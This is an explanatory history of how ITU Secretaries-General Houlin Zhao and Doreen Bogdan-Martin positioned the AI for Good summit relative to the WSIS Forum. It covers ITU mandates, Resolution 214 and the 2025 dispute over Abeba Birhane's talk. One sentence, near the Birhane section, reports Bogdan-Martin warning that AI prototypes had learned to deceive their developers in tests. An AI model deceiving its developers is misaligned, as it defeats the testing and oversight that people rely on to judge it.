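# Houlin Zhao and Doreen Bogdan-Martin: how two ITU Secretaries-General placed AI beside the WSIS Forum

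## The ITU, its Secretary-General and the WSIS Forum

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialized agency for telecommunications and digital technologies, with headquarters in Geneva and 194 member states. The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in 2003 and 2005. To continue its work, the ITU and three other UN bodies organize the WSIS Forum, an annual meeting in Geneva on digital development. Since 2017 the ITU has also run AI for Good, a summit on using artificial intelligence for development. Two successive Secretaries-General, Houlin Zhao and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, shaped the relationship between the two events. Neither could decide the ITU's role in AI, because the member states make that decision.

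### The agency and its mandate

Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to make their telegraph networks work together. Today the agency coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's signals do not disrupt another's. It also develops technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. Besides states, its members include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations, according to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Only states vote at the conference that sets policy.

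Part of this work produces law. The Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations bind every member state, and governments revise them at dedicated world conferences.

Article 1 of the ITU's Constitution, the agency's basic treaty, does not mention AI among the agency's purposes. The closest clauses commit the ITU to spreading the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to everyone, and to working with other international organizations to promote a "broader approach" to telecommunications in the information society. These clauses are broad enough to cover a conference about AI, but it is much harder to read them as authority to write rules for AI.

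### What the Secretary-General can and cannot do

The ITU's highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where delegations from member states meet every four years to set general policy and financial limits, adopt the strategic plan and elect the agency's leaders. Each state has one vote. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states governs on their behalf. It meets every year in Geneva, oversees the secretariat and prepares the next strategic and financial plans. According to the ITU (2026), in spring 2026 the Council approved the operational plan for the following year and endorsed a draft strategic plan for that November's Plenipotentiary Conference.

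The Secretary-General runs the General Secretariat and is the ITU's legal representative. Under Article 11 of the Constitution, the Secretary-General also coordinates the agency's activities, supplies information for the strategic plan, coordinates the plan's implementation, and answers to the Council for finances and administration. A second treaty, the Convention, adds other functions. The ITU's *General Secretariat* page lists organizing key meetings, communications and strategic planning among the secretariat's tasks. Much of a Secretary-General's influence probably comes from this work, through choosing which meetings to propose, whom to invite, what to say in speeches and which ideas to put before the Council.

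The limits on the Secretary-General are considerable. According to the ITU's guide to the election process, other UN agencies have one elected head, whereas the ITU has five elected officials. Member states, rather than the Secretary-General, therefore choose the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the radio, standardization and development bureaux. All five officials may serve at most two four-year terms in the same post.

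Member states also give the Secretary-General orders, in resolution passages that open with "instructs the Secretary-General" and then list numbered tasks. At the 2022 conference in Bucharest, states told the Secretary-General and the bureau directors to take an active part in international discussions on multilingual internet domain names and to report to the Council on the subject every year (ITU, 2022). States assign work on WSIS in the same way. A Plenipotentiary resolution and a Council resolution required the Secretary-General to write ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's Overall Review of the Implementation* (2026).

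A single government, however, may not instruct the Secretary-General. Article 27 of the Constitution forbids elected officials to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority, and requires member states not to try to influence them. This rule is in slight tension with the way officials are elected, since every candidate must be a national of the state that proposes them.

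### The summit and its Action Lines

WSIS met in Geneva in 2003, where it produced a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, and in Tunis in 2005, where it produced a Commitment and an Agenda. GISWatch's *Post-WSIS Spaces for Building a Global Information Society* treats these four documents as the key reference points for everything that followed. Under the Geneva targets listed in ITU's *WSIS Forum 2009* (2009), governments aimed by 2015 to connect libraries, hospitals and public offices, adapt school curricula, and bring information and communication technologies (ICTs) within reach of more than half the world's people.

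At Tunis, governments argued over who should run the internet and agreed to ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a separate Internet Governance Forum. They also set out how the follow-up to the summit would work in a text called the Tunis Agenda. An annex to it lists UN bodies as "possible moderators/facilitators" for each of the Geneva plan's eleven fields of work, known as Action Lines. Besides the ITU, the bodies listed most often are UNESCO (education, science and culture), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNCTAD (trade and development), and the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), through which governments oversee the UN's economic and social work.

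| Action Line | Field | ITU listed in 2005? | Other bodies listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | How governments and others promote ICTs | Yes | ECOSOC, regional commissions |
| C2 | Networks and other infrastructure | Yes, alone | None |
| C3 | Public access to knowledge | Yes | UNESCO |
| C4 | Skills and training (capacity building) | Yes | UNCTAD, UNDP, UNESCO |
| C5 | Trust and security online | Yes, alone | None |
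| C6 | Laws and regulation (the enabling environment) | Yes | UNCTAD, UNDP, regional commissions |
| C7 | Uses of ICTs in eight areas, such as health and agriculture | Yes, in every area | Different agencies in each area |
| C8 | Languages, cultures and local content | No | UNESCO |
| C9 | Media | No | UNESCO |
| C10 | Ethics | No | ECOSOC, UNESCO |
| C11 | Cooperation among countries and within regions | Yes | ECOSOC, UNDP, UNESCO, regional commissions |

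The ITU now leads four of these: infrastructure (C2), capacity building (C4), confidence and security (C5) and the enabling environment (C6), meaning the legal and regulatory conditions for digital development. *WSIS Action Lines and Facilitators*, a table by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), lists all four. ITU's *The eleven WSIS action lines* (2006) listed the agency as lead facilitator of two. As late as 2022, one of the Bucharest resolutions referred to the tasks assigned to the ITU under C2, C5 and C6, but not C4.

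AI has no Action Line of its own. Parts of it fall within the ITU's fields through networks, skills and security, but the WSIS texts assign the ethics of the information society to UNESCO and ECOSOC and do not list the ITU for that line. An ITU Secretary-General who speaks about AI in general is therefore addressing a subject that those texts divide among several agencies.

Leading an Action Line also carries limited authority. According to ITU's *Action Line Facilitators* page, facilitators promote coordination, encourage participation, report on progress and present roadmaps for their lines at the annual Forum. To keep the follow-up from creating new powers, governments at Tunis decided that each UN agency was to act within its mandate, its governing body's decisions and its existing resources, and that the work was not to require any new operational bodies.

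### How the Forum grew

The Tunis Agenda called for the ITU, UNESCO and UNDP to organize a meeting of the Action Line facilitators, not to create a WSIS Forum. The three agencies held a first consultation at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 24 February 2006, and ITU's *Summary Report* (2006) put attendance at about 132 people from governments, international organizations, business and civil society. A year later the follow-up had become a "Cluster of WSIS-related events", which WSIS (2007) announced for 14 to 25 May.

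The first meeting called the WSIS Forum took place from 18 to 22 May 2009. Hamadoun Touré of Mali was then Secretary-General of the ITU, a post he held from 2007 to 2014. The amateur radio association ARRL reported in *ITU Secretary-General, Deputy Secretary-General Elected today by Plenipotentiary Conference* (2010) that he won a second term unopposed that year, with 151 votes from 157 countries. Four agencies hosted the Forum, and Panitchpakdi, Matsuura and Touré (2009), the heads of UNCTAD, UNESCO and the ITU, signed the invitation together. The ITU attributed the new format to open consultations with the people who had been attending the May meetings.

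That first programme had six high-level panels, on subjects that included cybersecurity, climate change and how to pay for digital development in an economic downturn, according to ITU's *Annual Forum follows up on World Summit on the Information Society* (2009). It also included thematic workshops, project launches and "speed exchanges" for networking. The facilitators' meeting that Tunis had required became one item on a much longer agenda. The facilitators held their sixteenth meeting within the Forum in 2021, according to eTrade for all's *WSIS Action Line Facilitators Meeting* (2021).

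This precedent is relevant to the ITU's work on AI. By 2009 the ITU and its partners had built a large annual event from one sentence in a summit document, without a new treaty. States could have objected but chose to attend, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked for the Forum to continue every year.

The ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and UNCTAD still organize the WSIS Forum, and Switzerland co-hosts. The 2026 Forum had more than 250 sessions and about 1,000 speakers over five days, according to ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes* (2026). It also had roundtables for ministers and regulators, prizes, an exhibition, a youth track and participant-run sessions. The United Arab Emirates was at the top of the 2026 sponsor list.

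### Where a Forum outcome goes

The Forum ends with a Chair's Summary, which Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, presented at the closing ceremony in 2026. By UN custom, such a summary is the chair's own account of the meeting and does not commit governments to anything. To gain more weight, an idea from the Forum has to pass through several bodies in which governments or UN agencies decide whether to take it up.

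The United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), which the Tunis Agenda asked the UN Secretary-General to set up, coordinates the agencies. Its chair rotates every year, but the ITU provides the permanent secretariat and also holds the chair for 2026–27. UNGIS can align the agencies' work and propose joint plans, which puts the ITU in a good position to draft and schedule. UNGIS has no authority over governments.

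The governments' own review begins in the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), a body under ECOSOC. Its members assess progress on the summit's goals and draft a resolution for ECOSOC to adopt. In May 2010, for example, the CSTD sent ECOSOC its *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation of and follow-up* (2010) as a draft resolution. ECOSOC has overseen the follow-up across the UN system since the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly* took up the Tunis summit's request that ECOSOC do so.

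The General Assembly, which sits above ECOSOC, holds the overall reviews. The Tunis Agenda called for one in 2015, a second followed in 2025, and the next is due in 2035. The text of the 2025 review, resolution 80/173, names the CSTD's report of April 2025 and the Forum of July 2025 among the sources it builds on. A Forum can therefore contribute to the Assembly's review directly as well as through the CSTD and ECOSOC. In the same resolution, the Assembly also told the Action Line facilitators to write implementation roadmaps and report on them to the CSTD in 2027.

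Forum discussions do not become binding rules at any step on this path. ECOSOC and General Assembly resolutions on digital development are recommendations to states. The ITU's binding regulations are made at treaty conferences, and Article 7 of the ITU Constitution does not list the Forum among the organization's organs. In resolution 80/173, the Assembly described the Forum as a platform for sharing information and best practice, dialogue among different groups, and coordinating projects.

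### Zhao, Bogdan-Martin and the question of AI

Houlin Zhao, of China, served two terms as Secretary-General, from 2015 to 2022. He had been Touré's deputy for the previous eight years, so he had seen the Forum take shape from the agency's second-highest post. In 2017 he launched AI for Good.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, of the United States, took office in January 2023 as the first woman to lead the ITU. She had beaten Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25 in the 2022 election, according to ITU's *Elecciones*. She won a second term in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, Pham (2026) reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

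At Bucharest in 2022, in the last months of Zhao's second term, states passed the ITU's first resolution on AI, directing the agency to continue AI work related to telecommunications and ICTs "within its mandate and core competencies". The digital rights organization Global Partners Digital concluded in its *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* that the resolution would not affect the ITU's mandate. It expected modest results, such as guidance documents and toolkits, but thought the text might encourage later attempts to widen the ITU's work on AI.

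Bogdan-Martin's ambitions went beyond toolkits. According to the ITU's account of the 2026 Council, she reminded delegates that one of her aims on taking office had been to strengthen the agency's position on the global digital agenda. She could pursue that aim through speeches, invitations and the calendar of events, as Zhao had before her, but only the member states could amend the ITU's mandate. Within that limit, what can a Secretary-General change by the way he or she presents AI?

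## Houlin Zhao: AI for Good begins as a separate summit, 2017 to 2022

Houlin Zhao started the ITU's AI for Good summit five years before member states passed a resolution on AI. He opened it at the agency's headquarters in Geneva on 7 June 2017, and opened the WSIS Forum there six days later. Both events were about using technology to reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030, but Zhao did not mention AI in his speech to the Forum.

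### How the summit came about

Zhao had already been presenting the two events separately. In a speech on 8 May to the CSTD, the UN commission that reviews progress on WSIS, he called the Forum the world's leading event on ICTs for sustainable development and did not mention AI (Zhao, 2017).

A week later, Zhao told the ITU Council about the summit. In *ITU Council 2017* (2017), he said the agency was already working on 5G, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to networks) but needed to "catch up with the industry" on AI. Seventeen UN agencies supported the summit by then. He described it as a chance to ask companies and universities how the ITU and the UN could help them. This time he did not mention the Forum, which was four weeks away.

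The ITU organized the summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions for inventors. By the opening day, 20 other UN agencies had joined as partners, and more than 70 companies and research institutes took part, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes "new frontier" for sustainable development* (2017).

Zhao described the background in his opening speech, which survives as a rough transcript in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017). António Guterres, who had become UN Secretary-General that January, phoned him in early February. They talked for about 40 minutes, and Guterres asked for briefings on AI. The heads of UN agencies discussed AI in March. Zhao said everyone who took part was interested in supporting AI, though there were "some concerns with some proposals". He did not specify the concerns.

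He also told the audience what he called a secret. Guterres had proposed a special advisory committee on AI, and work on it was due to start at the end of March, but he had suggested waiting until after the summit. Zhao took this to mean that Guterres was counting on the participants for advice on how the UN could work with industry. Guterres did not appoint an advisory body on AI until October 2023.

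This is Zhao's version of events, and it makes his summit look important. Guterres's public statements partly support it. In the ITU's press release, he called the summit the beginning of "our efforts" to make AI benefit everyone. He also sent Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, as his personal representative.

### Zhao's case for industry and Guterres's concerns

Much of Zhao's speech was about companies. The day before, the chairman of Nokia had talked to him about AI for more than an hour and a half over lunch in Helsinki. The chairman wondered whether machines would one day treat patients better than doctors, or sit as judges, and worried that governments were not keeping up with the technology. Zhao told him that Guterres seemed to think the same way, and concluded that the UN and industry saw the same challenges and opportunities.

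Zhao argued that the UN should begin by talking to the companies building AI. He said the ITU had worked closely with industry from "Day One" and that video on smartphones depended on one of its standards, H.264. At Guterres's recommendation, he would hold informal consultations on how UN agencies could work with companies and researchers to promote AI innovation and "create a good environment" for it.

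In *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit*, played just before Zhao spoke, Guterres (2017) agreed that AI could improve predictions and help governments serve people better. But he also named cybersecurity, human rights, privacy and the effect on jobs as real concerns, and warned that developing countries faced the highest risk of being left behind. Zhao raised none of these in the speech as transcribed. Their jobs probably explain part of the difference, since companies are members of the ITU and pay to take part in its work.

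The programme covered the risks more fully than Zhao's speech did. About 500 people attended, and 16 working groups discussed subjects that included privacy, ethics and poverty. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) shows that some of the sharpest disagreement was over rules. Nakamitsu pointed out that no multilateral standards covered military uses of AI. Robert Kirkpatrick, who worked on data for the UN, said that data was controlled by an unregulated "extractive industry" and foresaw a possible international convention on AI. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought any fixed set of rules would quickly fall behind the technology.

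Others worried about inequality. Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE, asked whether AI would widen the gap between countries. China had the population and the market to gather data, he said, "but what about the others?" *Stakeholders Collectively Designing Future Of Artificial Intelligence* (Saez, 2017) also reported that Ekkhard Ernst, an International Labour Organization official, called for developing countries to get access to basic AI infrastructure as well as data.

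Doreen Bogdan-Martin, then the ITU's chief of strategy and later its Secretary-General, moderated the closing session on 9 June. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, told the session that he had previously tried and failed to bring UN agencies and AI researchers together. He called the ITU's success a "near miracle", according to the ITU (2017) transcript. He also warned the agencies not to believe everything they read about AI, and said that useful applications often disappear because no organization exists to maintain them. His co-author Peter Norvig, of Google, thought AI was often a small part of a solution and did not want to place it above the shovel or the truck.

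In his closing remarks, Zhao acknowledged that privacy, safety and ethics had been an important part of the discussions. He said participants agreed on the need for a platform where governments, industry and others could work through these questions. He promised to report to Guterres and to share the results at other events, including the WSIS Forum "that starts right here next week". He invited everyone staying in Geneva to attend the forum.

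### The WSIS Forum six days later

Zhao did not repeat any of this when he opened the Forum on 13 June. The prepared text in ITU's *WSIS Forum 2017* (2017) closely matches the rough transcript in ITU's *Official Opening Segment* (2017), so neither a captioning error nor a last-minute cut explains the omission. In both, he spoke about the SDGs, youth employment, and a programme of more than 150 sessions. He said that year's new features included a hackathon on digital health, a virtual reality track, a photo contest, TEDx talks and an innovation track. He mentioned "today's data-driven world" to introduce a symposium on statistics.

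Guterres also kept the subjects apart. His message to the Forum was about big data and mobile phones, which let farmers check prices and refugees contact their families. He did not mention AI, although he had spoken about it to the other summit less than a week earlier. *High-Level Track Of WSIS Forum 2017 Breaks All Records* (De Geyter, 2017) describes two days of ministerial and policy sessions where speakers discussed the digital divide, trust and skills, but does not mention AI.

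AI did appear further down the programme. Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence for good* (2017) describes a two-hour session on 15 June at which Frederic Werner, an ITU communications officer, presented the results of the AI summit. Werner argued that developing countries had the most to gain from AI but were behind because of poor connectivity. Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity in the age of artificial intelligence* (2017) covers a second session, run that afternoon by an international federation of computing societies. Only the cybersecurity session has AI in its title in the contents list of ITU's *WSIS Forum 2017 Outcome Document* (2017), which compiles session organizers' submissions.

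Zhao therefore kept his promise to share the results, but through his staff and away from the main stage. AI may have had so few sessions partly because the ITU had started consulting on the Forum's programme in September 2016, five months before Guterres's phone call. Timing is a weaker explanation for the speech, since Zhao could have added a paragraph at any time. More likely, he saw the Forum as a meeting about access to technology for ministers and development organizations, and AI for Good as the place to consult companies and researchers.

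### Separate calendars

The gap between the events widened in 2018, when the Forum took place from 19 to 23 March and AI for Good from 15 to 17 May. At a press briefing during the Forum, Zhao talked about the digital divide, small companies in poorer countries and people without internet access, while the Forum's chair, Majed Sultan Al Mesmar of the United Arab Emirates, discussed AI. AI was on the agenda alongside virtual reality, blockchain, education and other subjects, according to *WSIS 2018 Focused On SDGs, Never-Ending Digital Divide, Role Of SMEs* (Saez, 2018).

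Zhao also told Saez that WSIS concentrated on development and "not so much on political debates", which he associated with the Internet Governance Forum. On that view, the WSIS Forum was an unlikely place to argue about who should govern AI. According to Digital Watch's *WSIS 2018* (2018), Zhao's closing speech gave gender, cybersecurity and the Internet of Things as examples of the week's subjects.

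In May he gave AI much more prominence. The ITU made it the theme of World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, which falls on 17 May, and Zhao noted in a circular that the day would coincide with AI for Good. The "Information Society" in the day's name comes from WSIS, so the theme loosely connected AI to the summit's legacy, though not through the Forum. Zhao spoke to the CSTD about the ITU's work on WSIS on 14 May, in *CSTD, Twenty First Session, Opening Remarks* (2018), and opened AI for Good the next day.

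Zhao's 2018 speech to AI for Good was more cautious than his first. *Artificial Intelligence For Good* (Saez, 2018) reports that he said the spread of AI, driven by big data, had "serious implications for privacy and security". He also wanted concrete projects this time, on problems such as crop yields and natural disasters, and hoped that AI would help bring broadband to people without it. His hope for broadband came closest to connecting the summit's subject with the WSIS Forum's.

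By April 2019, Zhao was mentioning AI in his opening speech at the Forum, but only briefly. He named it with the Internet of Things, 5G "and other new technologies" as something that had changed people's lives over the previous decade, according to ITU's *WSIS Forum 2019 Opening Ceremony* (2019). Then he turned to radio frequencies for 5G, a subject on which the ITU has treaty powers. AI for Good followed at the end of May. The pandemic moved both events online in 2020, and AI for Good became a year-round programme. The Forum was online again in 2021, and participants returned to Geneva for its final week in 2022.

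### The resolution that failed in Dubai

While Zhao built up the summit, the ITU had no resolution on AI from its Plenipotentiary Conference. He relied on the agency's general purposes and on the willingness of other UN bodies to take part. In 2018 the American advocacy group Public Knowledge noted that the ITU was formally responsible only for telecommunications, yet had hosted an AI summit and moved into electronic payments, cybersecurity rankings and the economics of messaging services. Connecting the hundreds of millions of people still offline remained part of the ITU's basic job.

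Member states tried to settle the AI question at that autumn's Plenipotentiary Conference in Dubai. The title of a conference document, ITU's *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggests that delegates had more than one text to consider. They could not agree on whether the resolution should limit the ITU's role. Some wanted it to exclude "regulatory guidance or governance for AI technologies", and others refused. Delegates abandoned the text at the final plenary session, which ran until 5:30 in the morning, according to RIPE Labs' *ITU Plenipotentiary 2018* (2018). ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, also reported a fundamental difference over how far the ITU should be involved.

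RIPE Labs, which belongs to the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, had a stake in the outcome. It welcomed the conference's overall result, which largely preserved the status quo, as the best it could have hoped for. It described the dispute over AI as part of a longer conflict between states that want the ITU to have a stronger role in internet governance and states that consider the internet outside the ITU's remit.

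The same conference also replaced "frontier technology", a term Zhao liked, with "emerging telecommunications/ICTs" in numerous resolutions. Zhao had used the term for AI in his 2017 speech to the Council, and in July 2018 for AI, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things in remarks published by ITU (2018). Some delegations feared that it could cover biotechnology and lead to a mandate over technology in general.

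States did compromise on other disputed subjects. After more than 30 hours of debate, they agreed on a resolution about internet services such as Skype and Netflix that run over telecom networks. Some early drafts had asked the ITU to look into regulating these services, but the final version dealt with training and best practices and, the Council on Foreign Relations observed, left both sides equally unhappy. On AI, neither side got what it wanted. The collapse left the ITU with no new authority but also no written ban on AI governance, and AI for Good went ahead the following year.

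### What Resolution 214 allows

The next attempt, in Bucharest in 2022, started from a narrower idea. In August the European states proposed a draft through their regional telecommunications body. Its title began *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (CEPT, 2022) and also named the 2030 development agenda. The conference adopted Resolution 214 that autumn. The resolution's title omits "in support of", but the phrase recurs in the instructions.

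The full text, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), gives the agency these tasks:

| Task | Scope |
|---|---|
| Continue studies, information-sharing and training on AI | AI related to telecommunications and ICTs, including ways to make networks more efficient |
| Foster the networks and services that AI depends on | The conditions for deploying AI, with no power over the AI systems themselves |
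| Keep working with other UN agencies through AI for Good and an online repository of AI projects | Uses of AI for sustainable development |
| Share information and advice, particularly with developing countries | AI that supports telecommunications and ICTs |
| Report on all of the ITU's AI activities | Every year to the Council, and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference |

The third task matters most for Zhao's record because it gave AI for Good a specific mandate, which the event had lacked when it began. States named AI for Good in the resolution and told the Secretary-General to continue it. Similarly, the WSIS Forum was already established when the UN General Assembly asked for it to continue. Resolution 214 refers to the WSIS outcomes and Action Lines, but it does not mention the Forum or ask the ITU to bring AI into it.

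States left the word "governance" out of Resolution 214, avoiding the argument that had blocked the Dubai text. The resolution neither authorizes the ITU to regulate AI nor forbids it to discuss regulation. It keeps all the work within the agency's existing mandate and acknowledges that UNESCO, the OECD and the main international standards bodies were already producing principles, guidelines or standards for AI. A Secretary-General could use it to defend a summit, a training course or a study of AI in mobile networks, but would find it hard to defend an ITU code of conduct for AI companies with it.

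### Objections and replies

American business groups had been among those resisting a broader role for the ITU. USCIB, which represents US companies in international bodies, feared that ITU policies on AI could stifle innovation or favour particular technologies if states did not define the agency's task carefully. It supported the 2022 approach because many members clearly wanted the ITU to do something on AI, and using AI to make networks more efficient was a limited start.

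The ITU's best reply to the charge of overreach is that AI depends on connectivity. In its report on the 2017 summit, the agency argues that AI needs large amounts of data, that countries can produce such data only if they digitize on a large scale, and that they cannot do this without affordable broadband, which is the ITU's business. This is a good argument for ITU work on networks and on poorer countries' access to AI, but it does not cover the questions that Guterres, Nakamitsu and Kirkpatrick raised about human rights, weapons and the ownership of data, which better broadband would not resolve.

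Zhao also answered that he was offering a place to talk rather than a regulator. This fits what he did, since AI for Good produced non-binding reports and projects. But critics of the ITU also worry about who takes part once talk turns into policy. AI for Good was open to companies, academics and campaigners, whereas only governments vote on ITU resolutions. Global Partners Digital reported with regret that attempts at Bucharest to open the ITU's discussions of internet policy to more participants had failed. The summit's openness is therefore only partly reassuring.

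Zhao left office at the end of 2022, less than three months after the conference adopted Resolution 214, and the duty to report on it passed to Bogdan-Martin. She was still reporting on the resolution in March 2026, when the secretariat submitted ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) to the Council.

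## Doreen Bogdan-Martin: from earlier WSIS work to the twenty-year review, up to 2025

Zhao had kept the WSIS Forum and AI for Good separate, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin did the same in 2023, her first year as Secretary-General. In 2024 she brought them into the same week. In July 2025 she told the AI for Good audience that the outcomes of WSIS should guide AI governance. By then, UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, a new agreement on digital cooperation and AI, and the ITU had a large stake in whether the WSIS process or new UN bodies would carry it out.

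### Work on WSIS before 2023

Bogdan-Martin joined the ITU in 1994 and held senior posts there for 15 years before becoming Secretary-General, but there is little published evidence of her work on WSIS in that time. *Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, a profile by the International Institute of Communications from her years as a bureau director, does not mention WSIS.

From 2008 to 2018, Bogdan-Martin led the ITU's Strategic Planning and Membership Department. She also coordinated the agency's dealings with the rest of the UN and set up its liaison office in New York. These jobs probably involved WSIS, since UN agencies share the summit's follow-up and her department belonged to the General Secretariat, though this is an inference from her posts. Touré and Zhao were the Forum's public faces in those years.

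Firmer evidence comes from the opening of the WSIS Forum on 9 April 2019, three months after she became Director of the Telecommunication Development Bureau, which helps poorer countries build networks. The ITU agenda for that day lists her as moderator of an hour-long discussion on ICTs and the SDGs, which also celebrated ten years of the Forum. One of her panellists was Amandeep Singh Gill, who was helping to run a UN panel on digital cooperation. Gill later became the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and head of the New York office that coordinates digital cooperation across the UN.

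Most of her better-known work was on connectivity and regulation in general. She coordinated the Broadband Commission, helped create an annual symposium for telecom regulators, promoted the EQUALS partnership for gender equality online, and co-created Giga, a programme with UNICEF to connect schools. This work overlaps with WSIS, which also aims to close the digital divide, but counting it as WSIS work would mean counting nearly everything the ITU does for developing countries.

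### The 2023 keynote

Bogdan-Martin opened her first WSIS Forum as Secretary-General on 14 March 2023. The five-day meeting drew more than 2,700 people from over 150 countries, on site and online, according to eTrade for all (2023). ITU's *WSIS Forum 2023* (2023) reports that she urged leaders to use the digital revolution to improve billions of lives. She also praised the mix of governments, companies, academics and civil society as the "enduring strength" of the process, according to ITU's *WSIS 2023* (2023).

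AI for Good followed almost four months later, on 6 and 7 July. It was the first summit since ChatGPT had brought generative AI, which produces text and images on request, to a mass audience. In her keynote, published by the ITU, Bogdan-Martin said that even the biggest names in technology had found the experience "mind-blowing" and that the ITU had spent six years preparing for this moment.

Bogdan-Martin described three possible futures. In the first, AI helps cure diseases and cut food waste, and in 2030 UN members celebrate reaching the SDGs. In the second, AI develops unchecked, putting millions of jobs at risk and spreading disinformation. In the third, AI brings breakthroughs in health and education, but wealthy countries take most of the benefits. She attributed the difference to governance. The first future came about because governments had agreed global rules that still left room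 for innovation.

She then asked participants to help the world understand what regulations and "guardrails" AI needed, and said the summit was the place for concrete proposals. Zhao's 2017 opening speech, by contrast, had mostly been about working with companies. Her request went further than Resolution 214, in which member states had avoided the word "governance" nine months earlier. But she stayed within the resolution by asking others to propose rules, without offering to have the ITU write them.

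She presented AI for Good as "the UN's primary platform for AI", with more than 40 partner agencies, and did not mention WSIS.

### One week in May 2024

By 2024 the WSIS and AI meetings fell in the same week, according to the list of speeches in ITU's *Secretary-General's corner*. Bogdan-Martin opened the WSIS meeting on 27 May, spoke at the first AI Governance Day on 29 May, and gave speeches at AI for Good on 30 and 31 May. The WSIS meeting was called the WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event that year because the UN was preparing its twenty-year review of the summit.

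The shared week let a minister from a small country attend everything on one trip. It also put governments next to AI for Good, a summit that Zhao had designed mainly for companies and researchers. Bogdan-Martin needed governments there if the summit was to discuss rules.

That April, in *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024), she had told journalists that AI Governance Day would be about moving from principles to implementation. Only 15 per cent of the member states that answered an ITU survey had an AI policy. She also cited a white paper, led by the ITU and UNESCO, that identified about 50 existing UN agreements and policies that could inform AI governance. She would soon make a similar argument about WSIS, that the UN already had much of what it needed.

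ITU's *AI Governance Day* describes a morning of roundtables with governments, companies, academics and civil society, and a live link to the leaders of Guterres's advisory body on AI, who were meeting in Singapore. Bogdan-Martin called the morning "ground zero for AI governance innovation" and told participants that ITU wanted to provide "the most inclusive, diverse, neutral, and global platform" for AI.

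In her opening speech to the WSIS meeting two days earlier, *WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event* (2024), she discussed inequality between countries, digital wallets and the 2.6 billion people who were still offline. She praised the Action Lines for keeping up with "new and emerging technologies" but did not mention AI, even though the two events were now days apart. Zhao had also left AI out of his opening speech in 2017.

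She made the connection at AI for Good instead. In *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024), she warned that national and regional rules on AI could become fragmented and that many countries had no part in writing them. She named the UN Summit of the Future that September and the twenty-year review of WSIS as two chances to bring these efforts together.

Guterres visited the ITU Council two weeks later and called AI for Good "a great illustration" of how sharing best practice can bring change. In his speech, published by UN Geneva (2024), he cited more than 400 projects from 47 UN agencies in areas such as health and disaster response. He gave AI for Good valuable support as a showcase of useful applications, a more modest role than the one Bogdan-Martin had claimed for AI Governance Day.

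### The shared week of July 2025

The events shared a week again in 2025, this time at Geneva's Palexpo convention centre. AI for Good ran from 8 to 11 July, with 53 UN partners, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The ITU (2025) counted more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries at the two events together. ITU slides for a later briefing of member states give the same totals for the AI summit alone, so the totals are a poor guide to either event's growth. According to the slides, 79 per cent of participants came from developed countries and 21 per cent from developing ones.

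Inclusion was central to Bogdan-Martin's case. In her opening keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she said that only 32 countries had the data centres needed for AI. She also described an app in West Africa whose developers had trained it on foreign breeds of livestock. It kept misdiagnosing local animals, and farmers stopped using it. She argued that governance should make AI fit local needs, and that the WSIS outcomes and Action Lines, strengthened by the Global Digital Compact, should guide that governance.

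She returned to this on 10 July at the AI Governance Dialogue, the successor to the previous year's AI Governance Day. In Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), she called WSIS and the Compact a "compass" but said the world also needed inclusion, skills and technical standards. She said more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance, and thought the UN's reach could help to change that.

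In two years, WSIS had gone from being absent from her AI speeches to being one of their main reference points. The Action Lines on networks and skills fit her points about data centres and training. But they offer very little guidance on another problem she warned of in the keynote, that AI prototypes had learned to deceive their developers in tests.

### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's talk

About an hour after that keynote, Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a talk that the organizers had nearly cancelled. The talk was about "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, a blog post, says that organizers approached her two hours beforehand and told her to alter the talk substantially or withdraw. She had sent them an abstract more than a month earlier and her slides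 a week earlier.

At the organizers' request, she removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that she also cut a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organizers told her to withdraw but reversed the decision about ten minutes later.

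The details come from Birhane, but she published both versions of her slides. The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. The news site Coda Story noted that the agency did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that she had received no apology. None of these accounts mentions Bogdan-Martin taking part in the decision.

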